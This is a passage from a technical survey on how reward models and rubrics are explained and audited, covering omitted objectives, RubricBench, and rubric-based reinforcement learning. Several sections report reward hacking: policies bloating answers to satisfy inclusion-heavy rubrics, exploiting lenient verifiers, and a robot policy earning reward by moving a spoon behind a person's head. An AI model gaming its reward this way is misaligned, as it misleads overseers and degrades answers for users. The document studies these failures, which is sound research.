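The last row is included because small weights can matter. When Chen and colleagues ran Obj-Disco on an open-source reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, one run gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to length, and 0.08 to permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. Those weights may not be on the same scale as the ones in the table, but the proportions are similar. The residual variance depends on the square of the missing weight, so reducing the weight from 0.3 to 0.08 makes it 14 times smaller. A developer would still care about the permissiveness, but coverage of 98.8% would not reveal it.

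The inflated weight also leads to wrong predictions about particular responses. A response with average detail that is two standard deviations more permissive than usual earns a reward of 0.6, but the short regression predicts 0. When the rubric lists more criteria, the missing objective adds to the weight of every listed criterion that helps predict it, so the error may be divided into small amounts across several plausible criteria.

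If the correlation is negative, the omission makes the listed variable's weight too small instead. If there is no correlation, the weight is correct, so a weight that stays the same across different lists doesn't show that any of them is complete. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an extreme case in which the listed variable is the square of the omitted one. The omitted variable completely determines the listed one, but leaving it out causes no bias because the two have zero correlation.

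### How much a residual can tell the analyst

An analyst who finds coverage of 89% might suspect that something is missing, but random errors by the LLM judge can also leave a residual that large. When permissiveness has a weight of only 0.08, random error that accounts for 10% of the variance in the judge's detail scores lowers coverage from 98.8% to 89%. The much larger missing objective gives the same coverage with a perfect judge. Errors of this size are plausible. In a user study by Chen and colleagues, people's scores and the models' scores correlated at about 0.5, though some of the disagreement may come from careless participants.

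Chernozhukov and colleagues offer a way to limit the damage. In its simplest form, their bound is

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}} \times S$$

where $R^2$ is the largest share of the remaining variation in the listed criterion that omitted variables could plausibly explain, and $S$ is the square root of the residual variance of the reward divided by that remaining variation. ("Remaining" means after accounting for the other listed criteria.) In the first example there are no other criteria, so $S$ is the square root of 0.0675, or 0.26. If the analyst assumes that omitted objectives explain at most 25% of the variation in detail, the bias is at most 0.15, and the true weight lies between 0.60 and 0.90. If they allow 80%, the range widens to between 0.23 and 1.27.

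High coverage helps, because a smaller residual gives a smaller $S$ and so a narrower range. But the bound applies only to the weight of a listed criterion and doesn't limit the number or seriousness of the missing ones. The analyst also has to choose $R^2$ by judgement, because it describes properties nobody has measured.

### Completeness scores

Researchers who explain image and text classifiers through human-readable concepts, such as stripes, met the same problem earlier. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an analyst could find ten concepts that all matter to a prediction and still be unable to account for it. They add that concepts suggested by people may reflect confirmation bias. They proposed a completeness score for a set of concepts:

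$$\eta = \frac{\text{best accuracy from the concept scores alone} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

To estimate the best accuracy, they train a small network to reconstruct the classifier's internal activations from the concept scores, and the rest of the classifier then makes its prediction as usual. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they are as good as the full model.

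Yeh and colleagues show that leaving out one concept can lower the score from 1 to 0. In their example, each concept is independently present half the time, and the model's output depends on whether the number present is odd. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can only guess the output. A reward could depend on concepts in the same way. Suppose a reward model gives 1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. If half the requests are harmful and the policy refuses half of each kind, an analyst who knows only whether a response is a refusal can't predict its reward better than chance.

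A missing criterion is therefore easy to notice if the reward depends on how it combines with the others, and hard to notice if it only adds to the reward and correlates with a listed criterion. In the refusal example, however, an analyst who lists both refusal and harmfulness but fits a regression that is only a weighted sum will give each a weight of zero and may drop both. Yeh and colleagues similarly criticise methods that measure only the direct effect of each concept.

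High completeness can mislead in the same way as high coverage. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) simplifies the completeness score for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction. Its formula amounts to the accuracy of guessing the more common outcome, separately for inputs with and without the concept. Suppose a reward model approves exactly the permissive responses and ignores detail. Half the responses are permissive, half are detailed, and the two labels agree 90% of the time. Guessing from detail is then right 90% of the time, so detail gets a completeness score of (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 80%, even though it has no effect on the reward.

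### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

In a regression, a missing objective distorts the weights. In a concept bottleneck, such as Laguna and colleagues' reward model, it can also distort the scores, because the model learns the scores and the weights together.

Researchers call this distortion of the scores information leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it using mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the learned score and $Y$ is the outcome to predict, there is leakage when

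$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

The learned score can predict the outcome better than the concept itself could. A score can also leak by carrying extra information about the other concepts.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. During training, the model may learn to store signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

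An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage more likely. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) says leakage arises when the concepts don't fully determine the outcome, which it describes as typical of real data. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large fraction of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they tested, on data ranging from simple shapes to birds and skin lesions. The accuracy of the final prediction may not reveal this leakage. They give the example of concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. On a dataset of bird photographs, these models identified species about equally well after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts.

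*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because incomplete concept lists are normal. In its supporting experiment, a model with almost no leakage used 22 concepts to identify bird species and was right 47.6% of the time. A second model, with the same concepts and 500 extra unlabelled values, was right 73.3% of the time. With suitable training, the second model used the concepts in much the same way as the first. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its five largest weights matched the first model's. The average was 4.5 for two copies of the first model trained from different random starting points.

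This is a good argument for keeping the extra values if the aim is to identify birds. For someone explaining a reward, the 26-point gap is useful because it measures how much the named concepts leave out. An analyst could make the same comparison by fitting both the list and an unrestricted model to the reward. A large gap would mean that the residual isn't just noise, but a small gap would be less informative, because a missing objective that is correlated with the listed criteria adds little to either model's accuracy.

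### How training exposes a missing objective

The 89% in the first example holds only while the correlation between detail and permissiveness stays at 0.5. Training can change this correlation, because the policy earns reward for permissiveness whether or not its responses also become more detailed.

Suppose the average response at a later checkpoint is one standard deviation more detailed than at the start and two standard deviations more permissive. The average reward has risen by 1.2, with 0.6 from detail and 0.6 from permissiveness, but the short regression predicts a rise of 0.75. The 0.45 gap would be obvious in an average over a hundred responses. If permissiveness had risen by only half a standard deviation, as the original correlation implies, the prediction would have been exact.

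The fit can also get worse within a checkpoint. If the correlation falls to zero, coverage drops to 80%. If the variance in the responses' level of detail also falls to a quarter of what it was, coverage drops to 50%. A sensible check is therefore to fit the weights on early checkpoints and test them on a later one, as Chen and colleagues do when they hold back the last checkpoint to choose between objectives.

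Combining responses from different checkpoints can also strengthen the correlation between the two properties. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 within each checkpoint, and the averages of both properties rise by two standard deviations during training. An equal mix of responses from the start and end of training will then have a correlation of 0.75, which makes the missing objective harder to see in the mixed data than in either checkpoint alone.

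Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a reward model that fits its data well can still fail badly once training changes the data. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. They then trained one set of policies on the learned rewards and another on the true ones.

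| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the example movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give more reward for a lower signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. On the examples, this difference worked about as well as the actual distance. The trained policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and received a higher learned reward than a policy that fed them properly.

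These policies were trained on the imperfect fit, so training pushed them towards its errors. When an analyst explains an existing reward model, the policy has been learning from the full reward, and the gap may grow more slowly. In Tien and colleagues' main experiments, the reward model also had all the information it needed but failed to use the right feature. They also found that hiding relevant features could make the problem worse. For language models, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) describes length as a confounder of this kind. Length is closely related to what people value in a response, so a reward model may learn to reward length instead, and the mistake may show only when PPO changes the responses.

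### The cost of a longer list

In the first example, adding permissiveness to the list of criteria would correct the weight on detail and raise coverage to 100%. An analyst who doesn't know what is missing could list every criterion they can think of, but long lists have their own problems.

Correlated criteria get unstable weights. If the other criteria explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in one criterion, the uncertainty in its weight grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-R^2}$. For two criteria with a correlation of 0.5, this factor is only 1.15. It rises to 2.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and to 7.1 at 0.99, which near-synonyms such as "clear" and "easy to follow" might reach. At that correlation, the analyst would need about 50 times as many responses to estimate either weight as precisely as if the criteria were unrelated. The sum of the two weights remains easy to estimate, so merging near-synonyms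 before fitting, as Sharma and colleagues did, loses little.

Long lists also produce more false findings. With the usual 5% significance threshold, a list of 15 irrelevant criteria will produce 0.75 false findings on average, and a list of 1,000 will produce 50. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of criteria. The calculation below assumes that a criterion has a correlation of 0.1 with the reward, is tested on its own, and has an 80% chance of being detected.

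| | 15 criteria | 1,000 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each criterion | 0.33% | 0.005% |
| Responses needed | about 1,400 | about 2,400 |
| Judgements needed | about 21,000 | about 2.4 million |

The stricter threshold raises the number of responses by only about 70%. Most of the extra labelling comes from scoring every response on every criterion, which is why Laguna and colleagues looked for ways to use fewer labels. Fitting all 1,000 weights together would take roughly another 1,000 responses.

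An open-ended search has the same statistical problem as a pre-defined list. If it proposes 1,000 candidates and the analyst keeps the one that fits best, that candidate needs as strict a test as if it had come from a list of 1,000. The test can be less strict if the analyst uses one set of responses to propose candidates and another to test only the best few.

### Limits of open-ended discovery

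A search can find only behaviours that appear in its sample. If a behaviour occurs on 1% of prompts, the probability that a random sample of $n$ prompts contains no example is $0.99^n$, which is 37% for 100 prompts and 78% for 25. Chen and colleagues' method draws 100 prompts and keeps the 25 on which the current objectives predict the reward worst, while the simpler searches they compare it with use 25 random prompts. Keeping the worst-predicted prompts helps only if the behaviour appears among the original 100.

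A behaviour that occurs on 1% of prompts has a 26% chance of appearing at least twice in a sample of 100, and one example may not be enough for a language model to notice the pattern. An analyst needs about 300 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing such a behaviour at least once, and about 3,000 if it occurs on 0.1% of prompts. Drawing a fresh sample in each round of the search improves the odds.

Scoring the same 100 prompts against a fixed list wouldn't reveal the behaviour either. But an analyst who has already listed "permissiveness about illegal acts" can write prompts about illegal acts instead of waiting for one to turn up. Listing criteria in advance has this advantage only for risks that somebody has thought of.

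Correlated objectives also cause problems for a search. In four runs of Obj-Disco on the helpfulness reward model, every run found an objective about detail or specificity, with weights of 0.35, 0.71, 0.33 and 0.78. Omitted-variable bias may explain part of this variation, because the first run also listed length and the second didn't. It can't explain all of it, because the third run gave detail a low weight without listing length. The wording of the objectives and the judge's scoring probably matter too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that different runs can produce different sets of objectives.

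If two objectives are perfectly correlated across the observed responses, the data can't show how much each one contributes to the reward. Suppose each response's standardised score for detail, $d$, equals its standardised score for permissiveness, $p$. The reward $0.6d + 0.3p$ then equals $0.9d$, $0.9p$ and $0.1d + 0.8p$, and every other pair of weights that adds up to 0.9 fits perfectly too. A list that contains only detail leaves no residual that could point to permissiveness, and more responses of the same kind won't help. The analyst needs responses that are detailed without being permissive, or the reverse. Later checkpoints may supply some, and a counterfactual rewrite, which edits a response to change one attribute and as little else as possible, can create them.

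## How much rubrics written in advance leave out

Researchers can measure how much a rubric omits by comparing it with a second rubric. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to write rubrics for the same prompts and checked how many of the human criteria the models' rubrics included.

They took 1,147 pairs of responses from existing benchmarks, covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. They kept only difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists, keeping only what both supported. The criteria include requirements that a prompt only implies, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

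Rubric recall is the share of human criteria that a model's list recovers:

$$\text{rubric recall} = \frac{\text{human criteria matched by at least one model criterion}}{\text{all human criteria}}$$

If people wrote five criteria and the model's list matches two of them, recall is 40%. A language model does the matching, and it counts two criteria as a match only if essentially the same responses would pass and fail both, so "good quality" doesn't match "uses Markdown structure". The table shows the results for five methods of generating rubrics.

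| Method | Average number of criteria | Rubric recall | Model criteria that match no human criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

Even CheckEval missed 46.2% of the human criteria, although it starts from broad criteria that people chose. Zhang and colleagues write that long checklists miss "nearly half of the critical constraints", but the two they name, Auto-Rubric and OpenRubric, miss 59.6% and 52.5%. Longer lists don't seem to help much. OpenRubric generates 3.5 times as many criteria as RocketEval and recovers only 12 percentage points more of the human criteria, though the methods differ in other ways too.

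### What the model-written rubrics missed

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and to "handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. One response claimed to cover every case but converted only some queries. The other admitted that this was infeasible and proposed a converter for a limited set. The human rubric required this admission. The model's rubric required a particular software library and coverage of "all the cases", so the response with the false claim won. Zhang and colleagues describe the losing response as a correct refusal that the model penalised for "missing code", but their table shows that it offered a partial solution and failed for being incomplete.

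Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that assumed 3%.

In both cases the model's rubric covered only how to fulfil the request as stated and left out the criterion that a good response would question it. The safety results fit this pattern. Judges that used model-written rubrics picked the better response in only 25–39% of safety pairs, where chance would give 50%, while judges that used human rubrics did so in 89–95%. In the safety example that Zhang and colleagues print, the model-written rubric required every detail the user wanted and had no criterion for refusing.

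Across the whole benchmark, the judge DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with the human preference in 38.8% of pairs with no rubric, 57.8% with its own rubric and 84.9% with the human one. The gap between a model's own rubric and the human rubric was 22 to 28 points for all seven models that Zhang and colleagues compared this way. It would probably be smaller on ordinary responses, because the researchers selected pairs likely to mislead a judge. Human evaluators also did better with human rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, they were right 92% of the time with those rubrics and 61% with rubrics that Gemini wrote.

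Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash was 75.4% accurate with just two human criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

A model's final rubric may lack a criterion that the model is able to think of. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) studied rubrics that language models write from source documents. Much of what the short rubrics missed was already in the pool of candidate criteria, but the ranking method had not selected it. Looking at the documents from structurally different angles improved the pool more than generating extra candidates did. An analyst who cuts a long list of attributes to fifteen for convenience could also discard an important one.

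### Gaps in the human rubrics

Low recall can also mean that the human rubric is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues call a model criterion a "hallucination" if it matches nothing on the human list, but their reviewer discarded any criterion that lacked consensus, so some "hallucinations" may be sensible criteria. The matching is also imperfect, as the matching model agreed with human annotators 79% of the time on a sample of 200. *The Coverage Selection Gap* describes its reference rubrics as practitioners' judgement, not a unique ground truth.

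People may also apply standards that they never write down. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared automatic judges with human raters on several rubrics. The judges came closest to the raters when the rubric described a level by something visible in the text. They did worse when the meaning of a level seemed to depend on outside knowledge, such as how well learners of English usually write. The raters may have compared each essay with other learners' essays, although the rubric doesn't mention doing so. The data can't rule out other causes, including a tendency for the judges to avoid top marks.

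*Rubricon* (2026) looks for gaps in a rubric without using a reference rubric. A language model writes a response designed to satisfy the current rubric, and a reviewer lists what the response still lacks. A further step turns the valid complaints into new criteria and ignores any that apply to only one way of solving the problem. This should catch some omissions that the rubric's writers would recognise once they saw them, though it depends on what the reviewer notices.

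These recall figures don't estimate how many of a reward model's objectives an analyst would miss, because each RubricBench rubric is for grading responses to a single prompt, while Jiang and colleagues' fifteen attributes have to describe a reward model's preferences on every prompt. A list that general might include "honesty", which the strict matching rule would reject as too broad, but it would not include "admits that the converter can't handle all cases". The results are still relevant because language models also suggested many of the attributes that Jiang and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues used. If models tend to leave out the requirement that a response should sometimes challenge the request, the attributes they suggest for explaining a reward may have the same gap.

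### Judges that depart from the rubric

A judge can have the right criteria and still not follow them. On the same 100 pairs, with the same human rubrics, Gemini was right 83% of the time and people 92%. Zhang and colleagues read the judges' reasoning to see what went wrong. One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that response B didn't provide one, then chose B anyway for its better explanation. In another case, both responses to a question about hydration met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie by deciding which advice was healthier, a criterion that wasn't in the rubric.

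Scores on single criteria can depend on how the levels are numbered as well as on the wording. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels but kept their descriptions, so that the best level might be 1 instead of 5. Once converted back to the original scale, the scores disagreed with those from the original numbering more than the judges' random variation could explain.

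If a judge gives an overall verdict, the criterion scores may not explain it, because the judge may have reweighted them or added a criterion of its own. Computing the total directly from the criterion scores avoids this problem, but errors in the scores still enlarge the residual.

### Training against an incomplete rubric

When a rubric serves as the reward, the model being trained can exploit both the judge's mistakes and the rubric's gaps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two problems. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. One LLM judge, the verifier, checked the criteria during training. A panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) was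 used only for evaluation. The three come from different companies, so the results depend less on any one model's quirks.

Verifier failure means the training verifier credits a criterion the response doesn't meet. Mahmoud and colleagues count a credit as wrong when all three panel members reject it. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of newly credited medical criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. The most common mistake was to accept a response that did only one of two things a criterion required. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

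A rubric-design limitation is a fault in the rubric itself: it gives no credit, or too little, for a quality that matters. To find such faults, the researchers compared the original model with the one they had trained on medical questions using the better verifier. When the panel judged by the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%. These are the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7:

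| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", and only 8.6% to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for all other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could be bloated or misleading.

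For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more inclusion criteria tended to make more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were wrong hardly changed. The extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims. The panel's scale for factual correctness counts errors, so a longer response gets a lower mark even if its error rate is the same.

The panel also had criteria when it judged without the rubrics. Its instructions listed the five qualities in the table and included a rule that a response with many items, several of them wrong, should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. The experiment therefore compares a specific rubric for each prompt with a general rubric for all of them, and some of the preference for the original model follows from the general rubric's instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once and didn't test whether adding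 negative criteria would prevent the decline.

They repeated the comparison on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 in the first comparison. They link the weaker effects to the better balance of HealthBench's rubrics, which place 22.5% of the weight on errors and unwanted content. That balance can't explain the smaller fall in ratings, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the panel didn't see them when rating. The different questions may be the reason.

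In this experiment the rubric is the reward, so apart from the verifier's mistakes, the criteria and weights describe the reward completely. A developer reading them still wouldn't learn that responses would nearly triple in length. An explanation can therefore account for all of the reward and miss a behaviour that the policy learned to earn it.

### Adding criteria during training

Rubrics tend to be better when their writers have seen a reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a HealthBench score of 32.0 for policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers and 35.9 for those trained on rubrics written with them. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, revise the rubric as the policy's responses change.

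They give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this and get full marks, although one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. The difference is easy to see with the two responses side by side, but the rubric's author had no reason to think of it beforehand.

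OnlineRubrics starts with a human-written rubric for each prompt. At every training step, the current policy writes eight responses, and a comparison model, either the original model or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more. A language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs, describes differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new weighted criteria. About eight remain after duplicates are removed. The responses are then scored on the old and new criteria together, and the policy is updated using the scores.

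Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\times\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update that a complete rubric would produce and $g_R$ is the update from the current one. The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total size of the missing weights. If the missing criteria have weights of 3 and 2, the last factor is 5, and adding the larger one to the rubric cuts it to 2. The formula gives only an upper limit. Its proof uses the standard deviation of the missing part of the reward, so a missing criterion that every response satisfies does not affect the update.

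The table gives results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which an LLM judge compares responses to users' requests.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
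| OnlineRubrics, compared with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

OnlineRubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by up to 8.6 points over human rubrics alone, but by at most 3.5 points after adjusting for length. Training on human rubrics alone had raised the win rate by 16.4 points over the original model, but none of that gain remained after the adjustment. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from longer responses, as Mahmoud and colleagues' results would suggest. In a separate run on expert science questions, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, rose from 36.2% with human rubrics to 38.1% with OnlineRubrics.

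Some of the new criteria address the same gap that Mahmoud and colleagues found. One requires the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". Others require evidence or advice that would work in practice. The improvement suggests that the human rubrics had left out something useful, but it doesn't show how much, since the new criteria depend on what o3-mini detected and treated as important. Comparing pairs of responses worked better than looking at single responses.

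Shan and Shao warn that when a rubric and a policy evolve together during training, they can form a feedback loop, and the criteria can drift. A changing rubric also makes checkpoints hard to compare. An analyst can avoid both problems by comparing responses after training, when new criteria can no longer influence the policy, and then scoring every checkpoint on the same final rubric.

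## Searching outputs and preference data without a list

OnlineRubrics adds criteria to a rubric that people have written. Other methods start with no criteria and look for them in the responses of two models, in people's choices between responses, in a reward model's activations, or in its scores for every possible one-word answer. These searches have found properties that few analysts would have listed, such as a reward model's preference for freedom over love. Most of the searches establish only a correlation, and none can find every kind of property.

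### Proposing differences and checking them

In one design, a language model called the proposer reads samples from two sets of texts and suggests how the sets differ. Another model, the validator, checks each suggestion on other texts. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) cites papers from 2022 and 2023 in which Zhong and colleagues propose and test statements of the form "set A contains more X". It applies the idea to pairs of responses that two models gave to the same prompt. Without this pairing, one set might contain more poems only because more of its prompts asked for poems.

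A "vibe" is an axis along which two responses can differ, such as formal to friendly. In each round, GPT-4o gets 20 prompts with both models' responses, in batches of five, and proposes axes. The method keeps the most common ones. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then compare a separate set of pairs on each axis and give a score of 1, 0 or −1. Each judge sees every pair twice, in both orders, and its score becomes 0 if the order changes its answer. The method averages the two judges' scores and rounds away from zero, so if one judge's score is 0, the other's becomes the result.

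An axis has to pass two tests. The judges must agree on it, as measured by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

The minimum is 0.2, so if the judges would agree on 40% of pairs by chance, they need to agree on at least 52%. The axis must also separate the models, with an average score at least 0.05 away from zero. A model that is friendlier in 45% of pairs and less friendly in 25% scores 0.2, well above the 0.05 threshold.

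Two regressions then use the scores, one to predict which model wrote which response and the other to predict which response the user preferred. GPT-4o looks for new axes in the pairs where the first regression mixed up the models. Obj-Disco also returns to the examples it explains worst, but it compares checkpoints of a single model.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VibeCheck on votes from Chatbot Arena, where Llama-3-70b was about as popular as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus despite doing worse on standard tests. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to write ten axes in advance: creativity, detail, humour, formality, assertiveness, conciseness, logical rigour, explicitness, engagement and emotional tone.

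After three rounds, VibeCheck's ten best axes identified the models correctly in 80.3% of pairs, compared with 72.1% for the preset list. The figure was 68.7% after one round, so the search beat the preset list only after revisiting the pairs it had got wrong. VibeCheck had no clear advantage at predicting users' preferences, with a reported accuracy of 61% compared with 61.1% for the preset list. Dunlap and colleagues describe this as a win for VibeCheck in their introduction, but call the two accuracies similar in the caption to the results. One likely reason for the lack of a clear advantage is that the search looks for axes that tell the models apart, and users may not care about many of those.

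The discovered axes were more informative than these accuracies suggest. Llama used more bold and italic text, gave more examples, and used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often as the other models. It also commented much less on ethics, and users tended to prefer responses with less of this commentary. A developer who relied on the preset list could have learned that users liked humour in writing tasks, but would have missed this preference because nothing on the list covers commentary on ethics.

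The researchers compared VibeCheck's findings with human judgement, using a list of ten differences from an earlier study in which 200 people looked at answers written by humans and by ChatGPT. VibeCheck found eight of the ten, although some of the matches are loose. For example, recommending professional help counts as a match for showing less bias and harmful information. It missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it sticks to the literal question where people infer what the asker meant. Dunlap and colleagues attribute both misses to the proposer, since GPT models themselves have these weaknesses. An invented fact is also hard to spot by comparing two texts, because a false reference can look exactly like a real one.

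The preference results can also mislead when one model wins most of the time. On maths problems that both GPT-4o and Llama-3-405B had solved, LLM judges preferred GPT-4o's answer in 76% of cases. Five axes, including Llama's overlong explanations, identified which model wrote an answer 97.1% of the time and predicted the judges' preference 72.8% of the time. But always choosing GPT-4o would be right about 76% of the time if the test pairs had the same balance. The judges may well have disliked the long explanations, but any habit that distinguishes Llama from GPT-4o would predict their choices about as well, even if it had no influence on them.

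Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of an axis from that of other properties that occur with it. They also report that different runs can produce different axes.

### Recovering principles from preferences

An analyst who wants to explain people's choices can start from the choices themselves. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse a training method called constitutional AI, in which a language model gives feedback according to a written set of principles, the constitution. They start with the feedback and look for the constitution $c$ that best reproduces it:

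$$\max_{c} \; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ principles in } c$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that a language model $M$ makes when its prompt includes the constitution.

The algorithm prompts a language model with one comparison at a time, including which response won, to generate rules that would explain the result, such as "select the more polite output". It then groups similar rules and keeps one at random from each group. The language model uses each remaining rule to pick a winner in every comparison, or marks the rule as not relevant. The algorithm keeps the rules with the highest number of correct picks minus incorrect ones.

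By default, it also drops any rule that is relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons. This removes rules that fit a few examples by accident, but also rare objectives. A rule about illegal requests that is relevant to 1% of comparisons would fail the test even if it predicted all of them correctly.

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on 30 artificial comparisons that followed three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often came close to these rules, which no standard rubric would contain. The test was easy, though, because each rule was simple and determined a third of the preferences.

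Real preferences are harder to interpret. On human choices from AlpacaEval, GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as with an instruction to pick the better response. This is weak evidence that the constitution explains the choices, because the model would have agreed with most of them anyway. A second experiment therefore used the same kind of data with every choice reversed. A constitution extracted from 65 comparisons was tested on 65 others, and the model agreed with 66% of the reversed choices with the constitution and 27% without it.

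The constitution clearly changed the model's judgements, but it explained the reversed choices less well than the simple rule of choosing the opposite of what GPT-4o preferred, which would have matched about 73% of them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the result depends on the judge here too.

Findeis and colleagues call a constitution a "lossy", non-unique compression of the feedback, so other constitutions might reproduce the same choices. This is the problem of correlated criteria again, and taking the criteria from the data doesn't solve it. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which *From Weights to Words* (2026) cites, similarly aims to learn interpretable descriptions of preference data.

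Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, recover criteria and then use them to judge new responses. Their method, Auto-Rubric, was one of the five in the RubricBench comparison. A language model writes criteria that explain one comparison, and a judge uses them to try to pick the preferred response. If the judge picks the wrong one, the language model revises the criteria and the judge tries again. Findeis and colleagues also test their rules, but they don't rewrite the ones that fail.

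The method then picks a small, varied set from all the criteria. It represents each criterion as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and measures the variety of a set $R$ by its coding rate:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Big(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\,E_R^{\top}E_R\Big)$$

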